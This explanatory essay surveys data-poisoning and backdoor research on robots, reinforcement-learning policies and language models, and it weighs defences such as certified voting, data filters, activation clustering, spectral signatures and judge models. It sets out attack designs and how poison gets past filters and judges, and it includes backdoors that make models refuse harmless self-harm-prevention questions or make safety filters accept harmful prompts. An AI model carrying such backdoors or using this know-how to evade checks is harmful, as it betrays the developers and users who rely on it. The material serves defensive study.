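*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested a backdoor on a physical robot arm. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table, which was supposed to make the arm ignore its instruction, pick up the cup and put it on a plate. For each of four tasks, the training data had 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones.

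With the cup present, the poisoned arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. It also failed its instructed task in 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so the cup probably didn't cause all 72 failures. The 46 completions are better evidence of the attacker's control, because the arm had to approach, grasp, carry and place the right object.

However, the attacker in this study also controlled the fine-tuning, which goes beyond data poisoning. Huang and colleagues used a copy of the model to design the trigger object's texture, size and position. To keep the clean demonstrations from outweighing the poisoned ones, they trained a separate set of added weights on each, then merged the sets. They measured how much each part contributed on one set of simulated tasks, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned.

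| Trigger object | Fine-tuning | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mixed data, two earlier attacks | 7.6% and 14.8% |
| Standard | Attacker's method | 20.4% |
| Optimised | Mixed data, one set of added weights | 68.8% |
| Optimised | Attacker's method | 86.4% |

The object's design mattered more than control of the training. If the 68.8% holds under a developer's ordinary training settings, an attacker who only supplies demonstrations could be nearly as dangerous as one who controls the training, provided they have a copy of the model to design the trigger on. Huang and colleagues did not test such an attacker on the physical arm.

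In the earlier attacks, the robot nearly always responded to the trigger by moving towards the object, but it often failed to finish the task. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean demonstrations, the full attack still worked in 73.4% of trials, down from 86.4%. Part of that drop probably reflects a general loss of skill, because success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%.

The physical test used one arm and a few tabletop tasks, and Huang and colleagues leave tests with new surroundings and object arrangements to future work. The *BAFFLE* car and the driving task used to test the defence below were both simulated, so they don't show what poisoned logs from real cars would do.

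### Guarantees for policies

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence that limits the effect of a small number of poisoned trajectories, whatever they contain. The defence splits the log into, say, 50 parts, trains a separate policy on each and chooses every action by a vote among the policies. It assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's contents, so adding or deleting one trajectory affects only one policy.

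If 35 policies vote to brake and 15 to accelerate, braking leads by 20 votes. Each corrupted policy can reduce that lead by two, so the car still brakes after any nine additions or deletions of trajectories. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

*COPA* also calculates a minimum total reward. It follows every sequence of actions that the allowed amount of poison could cause and takes the lowest total. The number of sequences grows so quickly that Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps in Freeway, a road-crossing video game, and 75 in Breakout, a bat-and-ball game. The method also needs an environment with no randomness.

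With 50 policies and simple voting, an action could withstand an average of about 17 changes in Freeway, seven in a driving simulation and two in Breakout. Even the best-protected actions tolerated changes equal to only 0.02% of the trajectories in Freeway and 0.01% in Breakout. Splitting the data barely affected ordinary performance in Freeway and the driving simulation. In Breakout the average score fell from 97.6 to 60.3, although scores there varied widely between runs.

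Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the split with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that a few records can't change the result much. If $J$ is the expected reward of the policy trained on clean data and $\tilde J$ that of the policy trained on poisoned data, one version of their guarantee is

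$$\tilde J \ge e^{-c}\,(J - b\,\delta)$$

where $b$ is the highest possible reward, $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, and $c$ grows with the number of poisoned trajectories. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is negligible, the policy keeps at least 61% of its expected reward. Unlike *COPA*, this works in environments with randomness and for actions that vary continuously, such as the force on a joint.

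Liu and colleagues report that their Freeway policy keeps at least half its reward with up to 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. The percentages differ about 900-fold, but the number of poisoned trajectories differs about sevenfold, which is still a substantial improvement, because the datasets were very different in size. Liu and colleagues used 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is about 70. The *COPA* figure can't refer to the same dataset, because 0.008% of 976 is less than one trajectory. Wu and colleagues used 121,892 trajectories, and 0.008% of those is about ten. Even without any poison, the noise lowered one algorithm's average Freeway score from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9.

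Neither reward guarantee covers a trigger that appears only after deployment, because both concern performance in the ordinary environment, where a backdoored agent still behaves well. *COPA*'s guarantee for single actions can cover such a trigger, since the policies can vote in a state that contains it. But Gong and colleagues poisoned 10% of their data, at least 500 times the share that *COPA* tolerated in either game.

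## What checks on incoming data catch and miss

If developers could find poisoned records before training, they would not need to train 50 policies and have them vote. They do check their data, but most checks are designed to find broken, repeated or badly written items. The order of the checks varies. For the language model Beam, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting web pages by subject, removing near-duplicates, applying rules and then running quality classifiers.

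### Format and distribution rules

The cheapest checks compare data with a written description of what it should contain. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, describe Google's system for doing this. The description, called a schema, lists the expected fields, their types and their allowed values. The system also compares the values in a new batch with those in an earlier one. One simple measure is the largest change in any value's share,

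$$d = \max_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of value $i$ in the two batches. If spam rises from 40% to 45% of incoming mail, for example, $d$ is five percentage points.

These rules catch crude poison. In the earlier log with two actions, a rule that rewards must lie between 0 and 2 would reject the record with a reward of 5.6. It would miss an attack that added 0.5 to each of the ten records of action B, even though this changes the average by the same amount. Comparing distributions doesn't help when the poison is rare. Adding 250 poisoned documents to 100 million changes the share of any value by at most 0.00025 percentage points, far less than the ordinary differences between two web crawls.

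Strict rules for web text can remove much of the text that developers want to keep. Beam's developers found that a standard set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of three categories of technical text they had already selected (science, code and mathematics). The total loss would have been about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of their unique training text. Developers therefore have good reason to relax the rules for technical writing, but the poison that worked best against Hu and colleagues' agents was also written in that style.

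### Deduplication

Deduplication removes documents that are identical or nearly so. A common method, MinHash, estimates how much text two documents share. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short word sequences in the two documents, their similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

and the developer keeps only one of any group of documents whose similarity is above a threshold, such as 0.8.

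Two 1,000-word pages that share only a 38-word comment have a similarity of about 0.02, which is far too low for a similarity filter to remove comments like those in the study by Graf and colleagues.

Deduplication works much better when the attacker repeats whole items. In the simulated attack on LAION-400M, the same photograph appeared at 1,000 web addresses, and removing identical images would have left one copy.

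Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found both repeated and unique documents among the output of tools that people deploy against AI crawlers. One tool served a small pool of generated pages under many addresses, so only 55 of 179 captured pages were different. Poison Fountain, a service that supplies text and code with deliberate errors, generates a new response to every request, and all 14 of its captured documents were different.

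### How much damage can pass an outlier filter

Outlier removal discards examples that are unlike others with the same label. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much harm an attacker can still do to a classifier after this step. Their filter drops a point that is too far from the centre of its class, either overall or along the line joining the centres of the two classes.

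Suppose the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned points to $n$ clean ones, and the filter accepts only points in a set $F$. Training then picks the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss on the clean points and the accepted poison. No point has a negative loss, so the loss on the clean points alone can't exceed this total. The total for $\hat\theta$ also can't exceed the total for any other parameters $\theta$, because training chose the lowest. For every $\theta$, therefore,

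$$\frac{1}{n}L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the summed loss on the clean points and $\ell$ is the loss on one point. The developer can look for the $\theta$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. If some model has an average clean loss of 0.05, and no point that passes the filter can have a loss above 0.5 under that model, then adding 10% poison can't raise the trained model's average clean loss above $0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. Without a filter, a single point could have an enormous loss and the bound would be useless.

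This becomes a guarantee about new data only if we also assume that the loss on new data is close to the training loss and that the filter removes little useful clean data. The method also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. Because it limits only the average loss, it doesn't stop a targeted attack that changes the model's output for one chosen email.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres. On two image tasks, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, they certified error rates of at most 7% for telling 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4%. On film reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which made it easier to create harmful examples that passed the filter.

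A real developer has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could move the estimated centres enough to get points accepted that were much more harmful, and the error on the digits rose to 40%. With 5% or less, the digits were still safe.

Developers can also look for outliers in text by flagging passages with high perplexity, meaning those a language model predicts poorly. This can expose a rare word used as a trigger, but fluent poison may be easier to predict than clean text. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a perplexity filter set to flag at most 5% of clean examples caught between 0% and 2.8% of poisoned ones on three tasks. On one task, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. Flagging the lowest-perplexity text instead would have worked well on two of the tasks, but a developer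 can't know in advance whether poison will have higher or lower perplexity than clean text.

### Activation clustering

Poisoned images whose pixels look ordinary may still stand out in the internal activations of a network that has learned the backdoor. Two detectors from 2018 use this difference. Both require the developer to train a network on the suspect data, remove the suspicious examples, and train again.

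Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed these steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run each training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network uses to choose a class.
3. Group the examples by class and compress each one's activations to ten numbers.
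4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every example to the nearer of two centres and keeps moving the centres until they settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The method relies on the network using different features to reach the same label. The network labels a real speed-limit sign by its normal appearance, but gives a marked stop sign the same label because of the trigger, so the activations for the two should differ.

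The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The sizes of the clusters can indicate poisoning. Classes with 15% poison typically split 85 to 15, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. A more reliable test is to train a new network without one of the clusters and have it classify the excluded examples. In the digit experiments, the new network assigned 90–98% of the poisoned images to their original class.

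With 10% poison, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the digits into clean and poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels instead sorted only 58.6% correctly. Activation clustering made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. However, poison made up at least a tenth of the affected class in all these tests.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead score each example along a single direction. For each class, the developer takes the feature vectors $R(x_i)$ from the trained network, subtracts their average $\bar R$, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top singular vector $v$ is the direction in which the examples vary most. Each example's score is

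$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

A high score means the example is far from the average in that direction. If the developer expects at most $k$ poisoned examples, the algorithm removes the $1.5k$ highest-scoring examples from each class and retrains the network from scratch.

The direction $v$ can reveal poison because a separate group of examples adds variance. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and the centres of the clean and poisoned features differ by a vector $\Delta$. This adds

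$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

to the variance along the line between the centres. If the addition is large compared with the natural variance, $v$ points nearly along this line and the poisoned examples get the highest scores.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The table shows what happens as poison becomes rarer. Its middle column assumes a natural variance of 1 and a gap of 10 between the centres.

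| Poison in the class | Variance added | Gap that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 11σ |
| 1% | 0.99 | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 77σ |

At 5%, the poison clearly determines the main direction of variation, but at 0.1% it adds so little variation that a natural difference, such as whether cats were photographed indoors or outdoors, could easily account for more. Detection may still work when the gap is smaller than the condition requires, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

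In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. One round of removing suspect images usually left ten or fewer poisoned ones. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 2%. Removal worked best when the model had learned the backdoor well. Whenever the attack had succeeded at least 97% of the time, at most four poisoned images remained.

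The method also removes many clean images. With $k = 250$, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. Removing them did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

### When poison leaves no clear trace

Both detectors assume that poisoned examples form a distinct group among the features of their class, which isn't always true. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned features can overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. The features may also come from a network that has already fitted false labels, as in Dey and Islam's label audits.

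Later tests gave much worse results than the original ones. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), activation clustering caught none of the poisoned images when they made up 10% of CIFAR-10. Spectral scores ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only 54.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper links the clustering failure to a fixed limit on the size of a suspicious cluster, but doesn't explain the spectral one.

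*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested both detectors on a system that recognises spoken commands. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned examples, along with 43% of the good data, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Activation clustering removed only 4% of the poisoned examples.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid comparing examples with each other, because very rare poison may not form a cluster. They compute the gradient that each example produces in a language model's output layer, and take the 16 largest singular values of part of that matrix. After scaling these values to sum to 1, they calculate the entropy

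$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

which is near 0 if one direction dominates the gradient and near 1 if many matter equally. They expect poisoned examples to score higher, because these have to teach the trigger as well as the ordinary task.

GradSentry caught every poisoned example in 16 tests on question-answering data, with four kinds of trigger. On one of the four datasets, only a little over half of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it wrongly flagged about 8–10% of the clean ones. All the attacks taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers, so the tests are weak evidence of how well GradSentry catches attacks with less conspicuous outputs. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 1%, which is thousands of times higher than in the pretraining attacks. At 20–50 milliseconds per example, checking 100 million documents one at a time would take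 23 to 58 days.

### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier is a small model that scores how useful a document looks as training text. It can remove gibberish and spam, but it cannot directly check whether a fluent statement is true.

Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through the published filters of three collections of web text. The table shows the percentage of documents that passed each full set of filters, including format rules.

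| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Raw web pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8 | 79.6 | 1.2 |

Poison Fountain's low figures are mostly due to a format rule that removed genuine technical documentation even more often, so they aren't evidence that the filters detected its errors. (The raw pages did poorly partly because only 28% were in English.) When Zhang and colleagues applied only DCLM-baseline's quality classifier, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

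The filters for StarCoder2, a model trained on program code, let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. About two thirds of the poisoned code contained errors, both before and after filtering. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this material, so its effect on a finished model is unknown. They also tested poisoned data from three published attacks that do change models, including Rando and Tramèr's, and it survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same data.

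### Language models as judges

A language model can judge what each item means, which makes it the most flexible check and usually the most expensive. It can recognise a harmful answer or a passage that turns into random characters. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Phantom Transfer* that language-model judges and checks for unusual word frequencies both stop standard poisoning attacks on instruction data.

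Language models used as judges are less reliable when the error is technical. Three members of Zhang's team read 322 of Poison Fountain's documents and found false claims, broken logic or misused software functions in 68% of them. The three agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six language models given the same instructions scored only 0.16–0.57 against the human verdicts.

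Some poisoned items contain nothing wrong. An accurate judge would pass Wan and colleagues' correctly labelled examples, and a comment that prefers Boeing to Airbus looks the same whether a customer or an attacker wrote it. The harm comes from the pattern across many items, which a judge that checks them one at a time can't detect.

### The arithmetic of rare poison

When poisoned documents are very rare, even an accurate check can miss some of them and flag far more good documents than poisoned ones. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a check catches 90% of poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 0.1% of good ones. It removes 225 of the poisoned documents and leaves 25. It also flags about 100,000 good documents, so only about one flagged document in 445 is poisoned.

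One person spending two minutes on each flagged document would need more than a year and a half to review them all. Deleting them without review would remove only 0.1% of the data, which most developers could accept. At GradSentry's false-alarm rate, though, the check would flag 8 to 10 million good documents.

The 25 remaining documents would probably be too few for the gibberish backdoor, since Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. But if the attacker supplies 2,500 poisoned documents, the same check leaves 250, and the attack is back to its original strength. In general, if a check catches a share $c$ of the poison, an attacker who wants $m$ documents to survive has to supply

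$$\frac{m}{1-c}$$

If an attack needs 250 poisoned examples in the training data, a check that catches 99% of them forces the attacker to plant 25,000. The web filters in Graf and colleagues' study also increased the number the attacker had to plant.

Using several checks together can quickly make poisoning harder. Two checks that each catch 90% of the poison would together miss only 1%, if each missed items independently of the other. But they may well miss the same items, because fluent text can pass a format rule, a perplexity test and a quality classifier.

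Attackers can get past a check in ways other than adding more poisoned data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reported poison that strong data-level checks did not remove, as did Draganov and colleagues in February 2026.

A developer can also check where an item came from, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using public announcements by the people who run poisoning tools to do this. Reddit users had openly identified three of the sites whose output the researchers found in Common Crawl, so a developer could have excluded those three without assessing their pages. But 88.5% of the distinct documents the researchers found in the crawl came from two other sites, run by the maker of one of the tools, and no Reddit post in the study had identified either site.

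## What held-out tests and benchmarks catch and miss

If poisoned data passes every check, the developer can still notice it by testing the trained model on held-out examples. This works well against crude attacks. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) used the *BadNets* method on CIFAR-10, with poison making up a third of one class. Accuracy on clean images fell to 84.0%, from 95.3% for a network trained on clean data, a drop that most developers would investigate.

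They also tried Narcissus, an attack that leaves every label correct, and poisoned 10% of one class. The trigger worked every time, but accuracy fell only to 93.3%. On road signs, the network with this backdoor even scored slightly higher than the clean one, at 97.8% against 97.6%. A developer who has never trained a clean version has no clean score to compare with and could easily accept both backdoored networks.

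### Tests without the trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in one ordinary input per million. The chance that a test of 10,000 inputs contains it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 3 million inputs. Even if the trigger does turn up, one extra error in 10,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. For a model that is right 97% of the time, the result typically varies by about 0.17 points through chance alone, so someone would have to look at that particular error and find it suspicious.

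An attack on one chosen photograph needs no trigger, and a test can catch it only by including that photograph. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that overall accuracy looks normal whether or not the attack uses a trigger. In simple models, the quadratic law for clean loss means that other inputs give little warning. Standard benchmarks also missed the poison in Alber and colleagues' medical models.

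### Validation sets that contain poison

If the developer splits the validation set off from the poisoned data, the trigger is more likely to be in it, but so is the attacker's label. Suppose 1% of the data is poisoned, and two models each classify 95% of the clean validation examples correctly. One has learned the backdoor and gives every poisoned example the attacker's label. The other gives those examples their true labels, which the validation set counts as errors. The two scores are

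$$0.99 \times 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.9505 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99 \times 0.95 = 0.9405$$

so the developer would prefer the backdoored model by a full percentage point. This effect disappears when poison is very rare. With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, a random validation set of 10,000 would probably contain none.

### Keeping the most accurate version

Developers also use validation results to decide how long to train and which version of a model to keep. When Wan and colleagues poisoned a 3-billion-parameter model with 100 falsely labelled examples, the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time after two passes over the data and 92.8% after ten. Accuracy on ordinary validation examples rose much sooner and was only 4.5% lower after two passes than after ten.

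A developer who keeps the most accurate version will therefore probably keep one with a strong backdoor. Wan and colleagues suggest stopping training early as a moderate defence, since poisoned examples are unusual and take longer to learn. Training for all ten passes with a learning rate one tenth as large cut the attack's success to 29.9% but left accuracy 8.0% lower. Both defences reduce accuracy even when there is no attack, and the developer doesn't know whether there is one.

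### Choosing a penalty with trusted data

A trusted validation set can help defend against sabotage. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied the penalty on large weights, which developers often tune on validation data. They trained simple classifiers and small neural networks to distinguish two kinds of image, such as airplanes and frogs. Each training set had 5,000 images, up to 35% of them poisoned, and each trusted validation set had 500 or 1,000. The attacker knew everything, including the trusted set, and designed the poison to raise the overall error.

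In the simple classifiers, the error rose steeply with no penalty or with one tuned on clean data before the attack. A very large fixed penalty limited the damage but made the classifier worse when there was no attack. Tuning the penalty on the trusted set during the attack avoided both problems, because the chosen penalty grew as the poison increased. The benefit was greater for neural networks, which give an attacker more freedom. A larger trusted set didn't always help, partly because this attacker could also use it to design better poison.

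Without a trusted validation set, a developer might use cross-validation, which splits one dataset into parts and validates on each in turn. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that this loses the benefit of a trusted set, because poisoned data ends up in both the training and validation parts.

They left targeted attacks to future work, but the earlier one-weight regression suggests why a trusted set may not help against them. With 20 poisoned rows and a penalty of $\lambda w^2$, the trigger's weight is $w = 20/(20+\lambda)$. The table shows which penalty gives the lowest squared error on three kinds of validation set.

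| Validation rows | Error per row | Best penalty | Resulting trigger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, answer 0 | 0 | Any | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Trigger, attacker's answer of 1 | $(1-w)^2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Trigger, true answer of 0 | $w^2$ | As large as possible | Near 0 |

A clean held-out set without the trigger gives the developer no reason to choose a safe penalty. If the set is poisoned, it steers the developer towards the penalty that leaves the backdoor strongest. Only a set with correctly labelled triggered examples leads to the right choice, but a developer who had them would already know about the trigger.

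### Finding clean examples in poisoned data

Many defences need a set of trusted data as a reference. Developers who get all their data from the web or outside suppliers would have to find that set within data that may be poisoned, and Zeng and colleagues found that even slight contamination can make these defences fail. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images with 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors cut an attack's success rate from 97.4% to 12.6% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 81.8% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned.

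Picking examples at random is therefore risky unless poison is very rare. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random set of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned example, and a set of 1,000 almost certainly contains some.

People are good at finding false labels but not subtle changes to images. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators to inspect CIFAR-10 images poisoned by 16 different attacks. Each annotator saw 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. The annotators missed about 8% of the poisoned images when only the labels were false and 11% when both image and label had changed. When the labels were correct and only the pixels had changed, they missed over 86%, hardly better than the 90% expected from guessing. The images were tiny, and people might do better with larger ones.

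Automated methods also did badly, and some were worse than random selection. One method selected the images closest to a reconstructed typical member of each class. Against the Narcissus attack, all 100 images it chose from the affected class were poisoned, although 90% of that class was clean.

Zeng and colleagues' own method looks for a way to divide the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. If $B$ is the part used for training, the method looks for

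$$\max_{B} \sum_{z \notin B} L\big(\hat\theta(B), z\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z)$$

and requires $B$ to contain at least half the data. A model trained on clean images should have a high loss on images with a trigger and a false label, so the best division should put those images outside $B$. Trying every division would take far too long, so the method instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training. It repeats this with several models, tests them on randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies, and keeps the examples with the highest average weights.

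On CIFAR-10, the method selected 1,000 images with no poison for all 12 attacks tested, but larger selections were less pure. On road signs, it could select about 4,000 clean images when the attack had flipped labels, but precision began to fall after about 2,000 when the attack had changed only pixels. In these tests, poison made up at least a tenth of the affected class or a fifth of the whole dataset. The method assumes that poison differs enough from clean data to cause a high loss, and an attacker who knew about the method could try to make poison that doesn't.

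Han and colleagues take a different approach and use a small set in which an expert has identified both clean and poisoned examples. They first train a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together. Each unchecked image $i$ then gets the score

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to checked image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. A larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the closest matches. In tests on CIFAR-10 with attacks that used no trigger, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and removed less than 2% of the data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. But somebody must already have found a few poisoned examples, which is the hard part if nobody suspects an attack.

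### Benchmarks that encourage developers to use poison

Benchmarks are public tests that developers use to compare models, and many developers look for training data that will raise their scores. The attacker in *BadNets* only had to avoid lowering the customer's score. In October 2026, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* described an attacker who raises benchmark scores to give developers a reason to use the poisoned data.

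The study fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, an unusual way of labelling the options made the model choose the first one. On TweetEval, where models classify messages as positive, negative or neutral, messages about artificial intelligence made the model answer "negative". On FalseReject, which tests whether models answer harmless questions about sensitive subjects, questions about preventing self-harm or drug overdoses made the model refuse. The poisoning rates were 5%, 10% and 2% respectively.

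The table gives the range of results over all tasks and both models for five ways in which the poison could reach the developer.

| What the attacker controls and the developer trains on | Benchmark gain (points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with an honest benchmark | 2.3–37.3 | 91.7–100% |
| Test questions, used directly for training | 19.4–53.2 | 87.3–100% |
| Test questions, paraphrased for training | 19.2–42.8 | 94.3–100% |
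| The same, after removing close copies of the test | 17.5–42.1 | 90.3–100% |
| Separate training data and test questions | 14.8–46.8 | 82.3–100% |

In the last row, the attacker links the wording of the instructions to the correct answer in both datasets. The model learns this shortcut from the training data and scores well on the test. The backdoor examples appear only in the training data, so inspecting the test questions would not reveal them.

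The first row is the most worrying, because the benchmark is clean and the developer never trains on its questions. But the gains there are hard to interpret, because on MMLU and TweetEval the study compared each poisoned model with one that had no extra fine-tuning, and clean training data would probably have helped too. In this setting, adding more poison reduced the gain, so a developer who compared the poisoned dataset with a clean equivalent might well choose the clean one. Some of the larger gains should also arouse suspicion, since models of this size answered 99–100% of MMLU questions correctly after training on the test itself.

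Paraphrasing removed some triggers but not others. When three language models rewrote MMLU questions, they removed every rare token and nearly all invisible characters. They kept the unusual option labels every time, and kept artificial intelligence as the subject at least 99.6% of the time. Graf and colleagues had found much the same when they rewrote web pages.

Stopping early would not have helped much, because all these models trained for only two passes over the data. On TweetEval with an honest benchmark, 100 poisoned examples gave Qwen an attack success rate of at least 99%. Wan and colleagues reached only 21.4% after two passes with the same number, but they trained at a lower learning rate and tested on new tasks, which is harder. After two passes, the BenchDoor models already had a lower loss on poisoned examples than on clean ones, so they were not slow to learn the poisoned ones.

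The attack was much weaker with preference data. The study trained two other models with DPO, using 10% poisoned pairs in which the preferred answer was negative about artificial intelligence. On new prompts about the subject, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the alternative in over 98% of the poisoned training pairs, but they usually did not write such answers. DPO can do this by making the rejected answer less likely without making the preferred one common. Sanderson and colleagues reached 100% success with DPO and only 2% poisoned pairs, so the weak result may depend on the chosen behaviour or the training settings.

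The study ran each experiment only once. It also didn't test whether real developers would adopt a dataset because of such gains, and a supplier's reputation or price could matter more.

### Poisoned judges

Many benchmarks for free text have no answer key, so they use a language model to judge the answers. Some developers train their own judges on answers that already have scores, and an attacker can poison those examples. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who teaches a judge to give high scores to any answer containing a trigger, then submits a model for judging that puts the trigger in every answer.

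The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to give scores from 1 to 5. The table shows the attacker's average score on 80 prompts, before and after 10% of the judge's training examples were poisoned, for three kinds of trigger.

| What the attacker can choose | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Text and scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
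| Text, scores and which examples to poison | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

When the attacker had the most access, poisoning 1% of the examples raised the average score from 1.4 to 4.6. Tong and colleagues describe the first row as web poisoning, but only the rare word helped the attacker there. They also put the altered text directly into the judge's scored examples, so the experiment doesn't show that text on an ordinary web page could have the same effect.

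Checking the judge's ordinary scores would probably not expose the attack. Before poisoning, the judge gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini on only 42.5% of clean answers. With 80 answers, that figure has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the average fall of 2.6 points after poisoning could easily be due to chance.

Tong and colleagues also poisoned two other kinds of judge. A safety filter accepted 82.9% of harmful prompts that contained the trigger, though it had accepted 45.0% before the poisoning. A model that ranks search results put the attacker's document first 96.9% of the time.

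Averaging the weights of two poisoned judges, one trained to score single answers and the other to compare pairs, lowered the attacker's score from 4.90 to 1.62. Developers already merge such judges to combine their skills, so this defence adds little work. Tong and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the backdoor, but an attacker who designed the poisoning of both judges to survive averaging might score higher.

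### What better tests would include

The validation set should come from a different source from the training data, or at least have independently checked labels. Developers should also look at results for each class and subject, which would have revealed the drop on clean speed-limit signs in one of Gu and colleagues' networks.

Private test questions would block the three BenchDoor attacks in which the developer trains on the test, but not the one that leaves the benchmark alone. They would also make it harder to promote a poisoned model through a public ranking. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 such rankings, 15 of which used fixed benchmarks. It classified eight of those 15 as publishing their test data and accepting outside models. An attacker could train a model to do well on the published questions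 and keep its harmful behaviour for other inputs. Some rankings ask users to vote between anonymous answers instead of using fixed questions, but an attacker who can recognise their own model's answers can vote for it repeatedly.

A second judge trained on different data can expose a poisoned one. GPT-4o-mini gave an average score of 1.61 to answers that the poisoned judge had scored 4.90. A developer could also reword some answers and see whether their scores change sharply. Tong and colleagues object to rewording answers before scoring them, because a judge should be able to assess style, but a developer could still score the original answers and use the reworded copies only to test the judge.

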